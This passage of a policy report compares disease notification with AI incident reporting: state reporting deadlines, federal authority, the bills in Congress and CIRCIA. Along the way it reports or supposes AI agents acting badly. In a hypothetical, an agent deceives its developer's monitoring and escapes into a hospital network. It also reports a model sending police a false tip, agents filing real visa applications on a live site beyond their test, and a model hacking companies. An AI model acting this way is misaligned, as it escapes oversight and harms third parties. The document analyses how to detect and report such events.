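| Emergency disclosure to an "appropriate" authority, all three states | 12 | 36 | Tuesday, 9 p.m. |
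| Report to New York's office | 12 | 84 | Thursday, 9 p.m. |
| Report to the Illinois agency and Attorney General | 12 | 84 | Thursday, 9 p.m. |
| Report to Cal OES | 12 | 372 | Tuesday, two weeks after the emergency disclosure, 9 p.m. |
| State passes the report to a federal agency | None | No deadline | Possibly never |

The state where the developer works could be the last to receive a report. If the developer made its emergency disclosure to a local police department, it could lawfully leave all three state offices and every federal agency uninformed until Thursday night. Under the 48-hour deadline that California is considering, Cal OES would hear within 60 hours of the engineers losing control.

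If the agent had deceived the company's monitoring to escape, the deception provision could start the ordinary reporting clocks at hour 0. New York and Illinois would then get their reports by hour 72 and California by hour 360. Without deception, the clocks start only after the injury has happened and the developer has learned about it. A hospital that doesn't know which company's model is in its network may take weeks to tell the developer.

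In an urgent tier modeled on disease reporting, hour 0 would be when the developer first suspected an incident. The developer would telephone the state immediately, say by hour 1, as a California doctor does with measles. If the state duty officer immediately decided that the event met the criteria, the state would have until hour 5 to call a federal duty officer under a 4-hour tier, or until hour 25 under a 24-hour tier. The state's call would still be voluntary, as a health department's call to CDC is, so a protocol rather than a law would set these deadlines.

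| | 4-hour tier | 24-hour tier |
|---|---|---|
| Developer calls the state | Hour 1 | Hour 1 |
| State calls the federal duty officer by | Hour 5 | Hour 25 |
| Position relative to the hospital failure | 1 hour before | 19 hours after |

One hour's warning probably wouldn't protect the hospital, because the federal officer wouldn't know which network the agent would enter next and few hospitals could check their systems that quickly. The greater benefit comes at hour 6, when the hospital reports a strange failure and someone already knows that a model is loose. That person could give the hospital the addresses of the servers the agent is using, possibly before the patient is injured at hour 10.

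### Can a telephone call keep up?

Software can spread widely in much less than four hours. In January 2003, Slammer, a self-copying program or "worm", infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Slammer followed fixed instructions, but *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available AI models could power a worm that "adapts its strategy as it spreads". Relaying reports from developer to state to federal government looks too slow to stop such a worm.

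At that speed, a direct call to Washington would also be too late. Containment in the first minutes has to be automatic, and the federal practices published in October recommend systems that shut down affected agents and pause similar ones without waiting for a person. A separate problem is that the Toronto worm ran on models anyone can download, so there may be no frontier developer monitoring it and nobody with a duty to call.

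The human part of a response takes much longer because people have to work out what happened, preserve the logs, warn other possible victims and restore damaged systems. In the cases that became public in 2026, the relay was rarely the slow part. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An instant relay would have cut at most a week or two from a delay of more than two months.

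Still, a few hours can matter when an agent is active, as in the hospital example, and a federal agency can hear the facts before the state finishes its own work. The developer could call the state's duty desk, and the state officer would add a federal duty officer to the line. Both officers would hear the same account and could ask questions, and the state would issue one incident number for everyone to use.

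Cal OES is well placed to do this because its State Warning Center already takes emergency calls around the clock, including reports of chemical spills. The Illinois emergency management agency has a similar center. New York's office will sit inside a financial regulator, so it would probably need to use a center run by another part of the state government.

A shared call would also avoid some of the delay caused by the transmission clauses. Officials in California and Illinois must strongly consider trade secrets and security risks when they transmit a report. If the developer speaks to the federal officer directly, the state has arguably transmitted nothing, and officials can weigh those concerns later, when they decide whether to send the written report. If a developer refused to speak with a federal officer on the line, the state officer would have to take down the facts, weigh the concerns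 quickly and call the federal officer separately, which might add half an hour.

The main drawback would be false alarms, since engineers required to call on suspicion will sometimes wake two duty officers over a badly configured test. Health departments accept false alarms for botulism because the disease is rare and early treatment saves lives. An urgent tier for AI incidents would need to be equally narrow, perhaps limited to models that are active outside the developer's control or ongoing thefts of model weights.

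The officers on the call would also need to know who was in charge. Texas could order a household in Dallas to stay at home while CDC advised and sent staff. Cal OES would have no practical way to control an AI agent running on servers in a dozen states, so the federal officer would need to know which agency could take over.

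## Federal authority: what CDC has and what AI incident reporting lacks

A federal officer who joins an emergency call needs legal authority to act on what the caller reports. Disease notification rests only partly on clear federal authority. Congress has authorised CDC to receive disease data, study it, pay for its collection and help states respond, but has not authorised it to make states send routine case notifications.

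### What the Public Health Service Act allows

CDC works mainly under the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The act gives most of its powers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates many of them to CDC.

| Section | What it allows | Can it make a state notify CDC? |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Investigating diseases, and collecting and publishing information about them | No |
| 311 | Advising states and helping them control disease, including temporary help in an emergency at a state's request | No |
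| 317 | Grants to states for preventive health programmes | Only as a condition of the money |
| 319D | Building a national network for near-real-time health data, in collaboration with states | Only as a condition of the money |
| 361 | Regulations to stop disease from entering the country or spreading between states | CDC has never used it for routine notification |

In its 2025 filing, CDC cites section 301 as its authority for the national system. That section covers what federal officials may do with information and doesn't require anyone to supply it.

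Only section 361 resembles a power to give orders. Under it, CDC can detain a traveller who has one of the diseases on a presidential list, which has included measles since 2021. A lawyer could argue that CDC can't stop a disease from crossing state lines without knowing where it is, so the section allows a rule requiring notification. But in 2021 the Supreme Court blocked CDC's pandemic eviction ban and read section 361 narrowly, as covering measures such as inspection and disinfection that act directly on the disease. A notification rule would be closer to those measures than the eviction ban was, but it would also require state governments to act, which raises a separate constitutional problem.

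CDC does compel some private parties to report. An airline pilot must tell CDC about a death or certain illnesses on an interstate flight, and a laboratory must report finding certain dangerous agents, such as the bacterium that causes plague. But if a state health department later confirms that a passenger on that flight had measles, it has no federal duty to report the case.

### Why states send the data anyway

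Federal money is part of the reason states notify CDC. CDC's two main grant programmes for this work pay for epidemiologists, laboratories, computer systems and emergency planning in every state, and the preparedness programme alone distributes roughly $700 million a year. CDC can require particular data as a condition of a grant, as it did with vaccination records in its mpox funding, so grant terms can oblige a state to send notifications that are voluntary under the statute.

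The Supreme Court limits the conditions Congress can attach to federal funding. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding to make the state expand the programme. Conditions must also be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the funding. Requiring disease data in return for disease surveillance funds would easily pass these tests.

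Besides providing the laboratory tests and field investigators already described, CDC places some of its own epidemiologists in state and local health departments for years at a time. Many state epidemiologists trained at CDC, and the people who send and receive notifications often know each other.

States also benefit from the national data, because each state's own data are more useful to it when other states contribute theirs. Suppose three people in Oregon fall ill with the same strain of salmonella. Oregon might never find the source from three cases, but PulseNet, a CDC-run network of laboratories that compares bacterial DNA, may show 40 matching cases in 11 other states. Investigators can then look for a food that all the patients ate.

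Taking part takes little work because, as CDC points out, departments share data they have already collected and stored for their own use. If a state with automated notification stopped sending data, it would save about 20 minutes a week and risk its grants and its standing with CDC. Every state has all of these incentives at once, so it is hard to say which matters most.

A federal recipient of AI incident reports would start with almost none of CDC's advantages. No federal programme pays Cal OES to review incident reports, and the three state offices have no shared training or long working relationship with federal AI staff. Pooling reports would help, but only a little at first, because three states that receive reports of the same incidents from the same few companies learn less from one another than 60 health departments do.

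### Compulsory reporting during COVID-19

Congress made one large exception during the pandemic. The CARES Act, which became law on March 27, 2020, required every laboratory that tested for COVID-19 to report each result to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Secretary's guidance that June let laboratories meet this federal duty by reporting within 24 hours to their state or local health department, which then forwarded the data, without names, to CDC.

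In July 2020 the department told hospitals to send daily figures on beds, patients and supplies to a new federal system instead of CDC's. In September it made reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Participation is voluntary, but few hospitals could survive without that income, so reporting was close to mandatory in practice.

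Congress had tied the laboratory reporting requirement to the federal public health emergency, so it expired with the emergency on May 11, 2023. The Medicare agency could renew the hospital requirement by regulation. That requirement lapsed at the end of April 2024, but a new rule restored it from November 1, 2024, as a weekly report that also covers influenza and RSV.

When federal officials needed data quickly, they required it from the laboratories and hospitals that produced it, not from state governments. AI developers are in a similar position to the hospitals, since they hold the logs and many want federal contracts.

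### The power CDC asked for

Rochelle Walensky, CDC's director during the mpox outbreak, asked Congress for standing authority to require data, so that CDC wouldn't have to negotiate with each state in every emergency. The Biden administration repeated the request in its budget proposals. In December 2022 Congress passed a pandemic law that covered data standards and modernisation but didn't give CDC a general power to compel reports from states.

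State officials objected that a federal mandate could add work without adding staff, conflict with state privacy laws, and make health departments answer to patients for uses of the data that the departments couldn't control. Some also feared that doctors would report less willingly if they thought the health department would pass their reports to the federal government. The later dispute over the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement makes the concern about how data would be used look more reasonable than it may have in 2022.

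A mandate would also have fixed less than its supporters hoped. It could have replaced many of the mpox agreements, but some of the demographic details that CDC lacked had probably never reached a health department, so states couldn't have sent them. Likewise, if an AI developer gives California only four short items, the federal government can't get the logs from California, whatever authority it has over the state.

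### What Congress can order a state to do

Congress might not be able to order states to notify CDC even if it wanted to. Under the Supreme Court's "anti-commandeering" doctrine, the federal government may regulate people and companies directly but may not order state governments to regulate for it.

The leading case on federal power over state officials is *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Brady Act, a federal gun law, required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to check whether each would-be handgun buyer could legally own one. Two sheriffs sued, and the Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that Congress cannot compel state officers to help run a federal programme, even temporarily and even if the work is light.

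The government had pointed to other federal laws that give state officials duties, including some that only require them to provide information. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion set the information-only laws aside because they did not make state officers administer a federal programme. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Court had not decided whether "purely ministerial reporting requirements" were valid. Her example was a law that requires police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

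The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether Congress can require states to report information to the federal government. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), it upheld a federal law that restricts how states disclose drivers' personal data, but that law doesn't require states to send information to the federal government.

A federal AI law that required Cal OES to forward a copy of every incident report within 24 hours would resemble the missing children law and might be upheld. If the law also required Cal OES to question the developer, check its logs and assign a tier of certainty, it would look much more like the sheriffs' background checks. Congress could avoid the problem by paying states to do the work or by putting the duty on developers, which are private companies.

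### CDC since 2025

States have less reason to take part in a voluntary system if the federal agency stops answering. CDC has been a less dependable partner since January 2025, when the new administration paused most external communications at federal health agencies. CDC's weekly bulletin on disease outbreaks missed two issues, its first such gap in more than 60 years.

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cut about 2,400 CDC jobs, including those of its childhood lead poisoning specialists. Milwaukee had found dangerous lead in its schools and asked CDC for help, but CDC refused because it no longer had the staff. High blood lead levels are a nationally notifiable condition, so a state could report a case to CDC when CDC had no one to help with it. The department later reinstated some of the employees.

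In August 2025 the White House fired CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. Several senior officials resigned in protest, including the head of the office that runs the national notification system. During the government shutdown that October, the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to about 1,300 CDC employees, then withdrew about 700 of them within a day or so, saying it had sent those by mistake.

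The administration has also tried to cancel the grants that support surveillance. In March 2025 it moved to take back about $11 billion in pandemic-era health funding, and in February 2026 it targeted about $600 million in CDC grants to California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota. Federal judges at least temporarily blocked both attempts in states that sued. States have less reason to cooperate if they fear losing the money anyway.

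Case notifications continued through all of this, which suggests that habit and automatic transmission can keep a voluntary system running through a bad year or two. The help that states get in return depends much more on particular people. States would have no such habit of reporting AI incidents, so an early period of unanswered calls could end the reporting.

### Who in Washington could receive an AI report

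The most likely federal recipient of state AI incident reports is the Commerce Department's CAISSI, previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Congress has not yet established it in law. Developers work with it voluntarily. It has no statutory mandate to receive incident reports and no power to require them.

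*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two Commerce Department staff members, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for the government to build AI into existing incident response plans. The plan also calls for the presenters' part of the department to work with industry on standards and response frameworks, a role closer to writing standards than to handling incidents. This is useful preparation, but a hospital with a runaway agent in its network would need someone to call for help.

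The October guidance from three federal agencies comes closest to an intake channel, since it invites developers to share incidents and near-misses. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). Incidents in ordinary commercial use fall outside that scope. The invitation is also limited to developers, and a state official with a report to forward still has no designated contact.

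A recipient with legal powers can investigate when a report is inadequate. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. CAISSI could only have asked OpenAI for more information. But it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the intrusion, and GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent outside investigation.

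The White House accord of September 29 does little to fill the gap. Six companies agreed to "robust internal controls", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the document as a voluntary statement of principles. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI the day after the signing, so for now a state has shown more power to obtain information about an AI incident than the federal office that specialises in AI.

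The White House's Super Intelligence Force could change this. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter covers reviewing how the government learns of breaches and hacks and recommending stronger federal responses "under existing authorities". The force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, has called incident reporting a central priority. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he cited the visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed on a live State Department website as a reason to consider making reporting mandatory.

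The task force has not imposed a rule so far. At its November meeting, it discussed ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences but announced no mandate, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). A full legal shield would need an act of Congress, because an agency can promise not to penalise a company that reports an attack but can't stop a customer or a state from suing over it.

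In the meantime, developers choose much of what the public and the government learn. In September, OpenAI adopted a framework for publishing cases of misalignment, including ones that harmed nobody. The framework is broader than any state definition. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

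### The dispute over state AI laws

CDC gives states grants to collect surveillance data, whereas federal AI policy has used funding to discourage state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

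An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the California, New York and Illinois laws remain law. The communications regulator's authority over AI developers is also doubtful. But the order makes cooperation awkward. The Justice Department's new task force on AI prosecutions has taken over the work of its January AI task force, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. A California official who forwards a report to the Justice Department could be sending it to the group responsible for suing California over its AI laws.

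The administration has a serious argument for national rules. Clayton calls advanced AI a national security issue and argues that the United States would be unwise to hold back while other countries continue. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports him saying that consumer protection law, product liability law and the Justice Department can already deal with many harms. His model is aviation, where the government promoted both safety and the industry. On this view, without national rules, a few large states would set the rules for a technology used everywhere, and companies would spend money on compliance that could go into development.

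Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that states may define AI products differently and that small firms would find compliance hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

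Cost is a fairly weak argument for federal control of incident reporting. The three laws use the same definition and apply to a handful of very large companies, and filing one incident three times is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. The case for federal control of the response is stronger. Federal agencies have classified intelligence about foreign hackers and can act in every state, while an emergency management agency in Sacramento cannot do much about servers in Virginia. A state's shutdown order can also affect other states, since California could switch off a model that hospitals in Ohio depend on.

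States reply that there is no federal law for them to defer to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so senators from both parties opposed the ban. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the panel that Keith covered that states can test approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He called three years "a lifetime in AI" when discussing one proposal to suspend state laws for that long.

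Fiefia also accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The state laws cover exactly those risks, so the two sides disagree less about incident reporting than the broader fight suggests. They still disagree about whether states should wait for Congress to act and whether states may require more once it does.

### The bills in Congress

Three House bills would each direct AI reports to the federal government, but they differ on who would receive them and whether filing would be mandatory.

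| Bill | Recipient | Duty on developers | Effect on state reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in July | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | Report within 72 hours | Bars states from imposing new substantive obligations |
| FRONTIER Act, as outlined in November | Not settled until the new text appears | Broader incident reporting | Keeps more protective state laws and overrides weaker ones |
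| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Report within 15 days | Unclear |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), consulting CISA | None; reporting is voluntary | None apparent |

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do the most. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, it covers four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. A theft of model weights that injured nobody would therefore probably be reportable under the bill, though it isn't under the state laws.

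The bill would also reverse the direction used in disease reporting, with developers reporting incidents straight to the Commerce Department and states receiving information only if they asked for it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that state attorneys general who opt in would get redacted audit reports, but it lists only the under secretary as a recipient of incident reports. Trahan's office told Broadband Breakfast that the bill would federalise the California, New York and Illinois laws (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

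On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, so California could keep its own reports and its proposed 48-hour deadline. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). His office has presented the original bill as preventing a patchwork of state regulations, and a federal minimum would leave some of that patchwork in place.

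The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It would probably miss the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Yet the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's shutdown power would go well beyond CDC's powers in routine surveillance, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

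H.R. 9333 comes closest to the authority CDC actually has. It would have NIST run a voluntary programme to collect reports of AI flaws and failures, with common definitions and a national database. A law like this would supply the equivalent of section 301, but without grants or field staff it would lack most of what makes states cooperate with CDC.

An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan came closer to supplying the money. It would have established CAISI in law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present annual budget.

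Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must start again. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the president vetoed a reporting law, overriding him with every member voting would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A federal minimum that the White House opposes is therefore far from certain, even in the new Congress.

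### What an agency could do without Congress

A federal agency could supply much of what is missing without a new law. It can accept reports that states offer, publish a telephone number and suggest a form. It could also start faster than CDC can add a disease. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs White House approval before it asks the same questions of ten or more people or organisations, including state governments. In 2025, CDC had to request this approval to receive case data on firearm injuries, although only four states then required anyone to report them. A federal AI office that sent a form to three states would fall below the threshold.

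| Gap | Can an agency fill it alone? | What would still need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| A named recipient with a duty officer | Yes, by order of the president or a department head | A permanent mandate and budget |
| A common form and definitions | Yes, if states agree to use them | Nothing |
| Technical help for states and victims | Partly; CISA already helps victims of cyberattacks | Enough money for AI specialists on call |
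| Grants to state offices | Only if an existing programme covers the work | New funds in most cases |
| A duty on developers to report to the federal government | Partly, through contracts and existing powers to demand information | A general and lasting duty |
| A duty on states to forward reports | No | A new law, which might be unconstitutional |
| Secure protection from public records requests | Partly, by promising confidentiality | A specific exemption |
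| An end to the dispute over state laws | The president could withdraw his order and the lawsuits | A clear rule on which state laws survive |

Agencies have ways to compel developers to report, even though the current approach is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports about their conduct without first accusing them of breaking the law, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Super Intelligence Force. Federal purchasers could also require incident reporting in their contracts with AI companies, much as Medicare made reporting a condition for hospitals. Neither method would reach every developer automatically, and the commission would need technical help to understand the reports.

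The federal government has also required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department before. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the department about their training plans, security measures and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished a permanent rule. The act's information-gathering powers also expire unless Congress renews them. A federal recipient created by executive decision in 2027 could be abolished just as quickly, so a state would be wise to keep a copy of everything it sends.

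## Building a disease-style arrangement for AI, and the alternatives

States could copy most of what makes disease notification work, on a much smaller scale, and could start without waiting for Congress. They would need a council of the offices that receive reports, a common definition and form, a standing agreement, a duty officer at each end, and a federal recipient that gives them something in return. Other designs either bypass the states or require them to forward reports, and all of them need federal action first.

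### Who would do what

| Part | Who would do it | Possible under present law | Needs state legislation | Needs Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | The receiving offices in California, New York and Illinois | Meeting, drafting, comparing totals | Clear permission for California and Illinois to send individual reports to other states | Nothing |
| Form | The council drafts it; each office adds it to its portal | Optional extra questions and a shared incident number | Probably, to make the extra questions compulsory | Nothing |
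| Definition | The council drafts it; legislatures adopt it | Sorting incoming reports into tiers | Widening what developers must report | Nothing |
| Standing agreement | Each state and the federal recipient | Signing it | Nothing | A secure exemption from public records requests |
| State duty officer | Existing state emergency centres | Taking calls that developers choose to make | Requiring developers to call on suspicion | Nothing |
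| Federal duty officer | CISA to answer the telephone, CAISSI to analyse the model | Yes, by order of the president or department heads | Nothing | A lasting budget |
| Help in return | CAISSI, CISA and the FBI | Model tests, warnings and briefings | Nothing | Grants, in most cases |

CISA already has an operations centre that works around the clock, so it could take calls more easily than CAISSI.

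The visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed show how the parts would work together. Hoefer describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a visa application form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

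Under the arrangement, an engineer who noticed the first application in May would report it to Cal OES as a suspected incident. Cal OES would number the report and send it to the federal recipient under the standing agreement. The recipient would tell the State Department, which could look for more applications and ask Anthropic why a test could reach a live website. Someone would probably have fixed the test before August.

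All of this depends on an engineer noticing the incident in May. Even then, California's current law probably wouldn't require the report, because nobody was hurt and the model isn't known to have deceived its developer.

### A council of state offices

The council would do for AI incidents what CSTE does for diseases. Its members would be the staff who handle reports, with one vote per state. Other states could attend and adopt the definition before they had reporting laws, as CSTE allows with standardized surveillance.

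The Supreme Court reads the Constitution as requiring Congress's consent only for agreements between states that increase their power at the federal government's expense. A council that recommends forms and definitions shouldn't need consent. Funding is a bigger problem, because CDC funds CSTE and no federal agency has an obvious reason to fund this council. Three staff at an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $600,000 a year, or $200,000 per state if three states split it.

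The legislators behind the three laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, have already worked together. In September 2026 they jointly called on AI companies to negotiate a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They could help keep the three statutes aligned, but the council's routine work needs people who read the incident reports.

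Triage would be a good first task. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, lists triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. If Cal OES treated an incident as urgent and New York treated it as routine, a federal officer would have to work out which was right. One of the report's authors has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least some specialist knowledge.

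The council could also invite developers to report near-misses, but California's confidentiality rule may discourage them. The state's public records exemption, as published on Counsel Stack, covers "a report of a critical safety incident". A near-miss isn't a critical safety incident, so a company that reported one voluntarily would have to hope that another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, protected the report. A short bill could extend the exemption to voluntary reports.

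### What the federal recipient would give back

The nearest equivalent of CDC's laboratory tests would be for CAISI to examine the model and try to reproduce what it did. None of the three state offices is likely to have the engineers or computers for this.

The federal government has also begun to offer states help with cybersecurity. An executive order on AI directs CISA to make it easier for state and local bodies to get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate, according to IAPS, a policy institute. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). If an AI agent entered a state network through an unknown flaw, the clearinghouse could help get it fixed everywhere.

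Information may be the most attractive thing to offer states. Federal agencies invite developers to share near-misses that no state law requires them to report, so the federal recipient could know about incidents the states have missed. It could send states a regular summary, and full reports if the developer agreed. A state that received these would have a practical reason to forward its own reports.

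NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this kind of continuing exchange from a formal report to a designated government body. CDC also separates the two. A monthly call between the council and the federal recipient would probably be enough for AI.

### Reporting straight to Washington

California and New York already allow for developers to report to a federal body instead. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. California treats the developer as complying with state law as long as it follows that standard, and treats a breach of the standard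 as a breach of the state act.

New York's equivalence clause is almost the same, but under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting*, a developer that takes the federal route must also send the state office a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California's text doesn't require a copy, and it expressly allows Cal OES to designate a federal standard under which California receives nothing. But designation is optional, so Cal OES could refuse to designate any standard until the federal agency agreed to share the reports.

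No suitable federal standard seems to exist yet. The voluntary practices that federal agencies published in October cover only training and testing, so they are hardly equivalent to laws that also cover models in ordinary use. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would match New York's and be shorter than California's current 15 days. But if California cut its deadline to 48 hours, the federal one might no longer be equivalent, in which case Cal OES would have to revoke any designation it had made. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline would be too long for New York.

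The two clauses would also have different effects if a federal office stopped reading the reports but left the federal standard in force. The conditions for designation would still hold, so the duty to report to the state would not return. New York would have copies of the reports, but California might have none. If the federal government repealed the standard, both states would have to revoke their designations, and that duty would return.

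Some federal proposals would take this choice away from the states. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would have the largest developers report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under a law like that, a state couldn't restore its own reporting duty by revoking a regulation.

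Anthropic's draft contains something close to the laboratory's separate duty to report disease. Outside evaluators who found certain imminent risks would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The duty covers risks that evaluators find, which may not include incidents that have already happened. California could go further. It recently decided to create a registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), and another bill could require registered auditors to report any incident they discover.

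### The federal law on cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, places the duty to report on the victim. Covered organisations will have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Those duties don't apply yet. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA.

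CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and sent the text to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The review was still under way on November 11, and the final terms and starting date were unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Part of the delay came from a funding lapse at CISA's parent department, which kept CISA from holding public meetings planned for March and April, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026).

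The size of the proposed rule probably made the work harder. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many commenters wanted a narrower rule. An AI law that covers a handful of developers should be easier to put into effect.

CIRCIA would also miss many AI incidents. As the victim of the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face would have to report it if the rule covered the company, but OpenAI might have nothing to report. No one would have to report the visa applications, because the State Department says its systems were never compromised.

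The law could still provide the independent second report that state AI laws lack. If a hospital reported an intrusion to CISA and a developer reported a runaway agent to Cal OES, someone who saw both reports could link them to the same incident. With enough matching pairs, officials could estimate how many incidents were reported to neither agency, as the Hawaii comparison did for disease.

CIRCIA's best feature for this purpose is its protection of companies that report. The act exempts their reports from federal and state public records laws. With limited exceptions, it also stops governments from regulating a company based on information they obtained solely through its report. If a company does not report, CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena.

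A company can also avoid reporting twice if it reports to another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A report to a state doesn't count, but Congress could extend the exception to states that forward reports promptly, which would give developers and states a reason to use the same form.

Protections in federal law can lapse, however. A separate 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress didn't revive it until November 12, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Companies that shared information during those six weeks couldn't be sure of the same protection.

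### How states report nuclear materials events

States do have to pass reports to a federal body under their agreements with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since 1959, the Atomic Energy Act has let the NRC hand over regulation of certain radioactive materials to states, such as those in hospitals and industrial equipment. The NRC still regulates nuclear power plants. About 40 states, known as Agreement States, have made such agreements.

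Suppose a crew in Texas uses a radioactive source to inspect pipeline welds and loses it on the way home. The company must call the Texas authorities immediately, and under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance Texas should notify the commission's operations centre within 24 hours. The NRC publishes a short notice and adds the event to a national database, where its staff can see whether the same device keeps failing.

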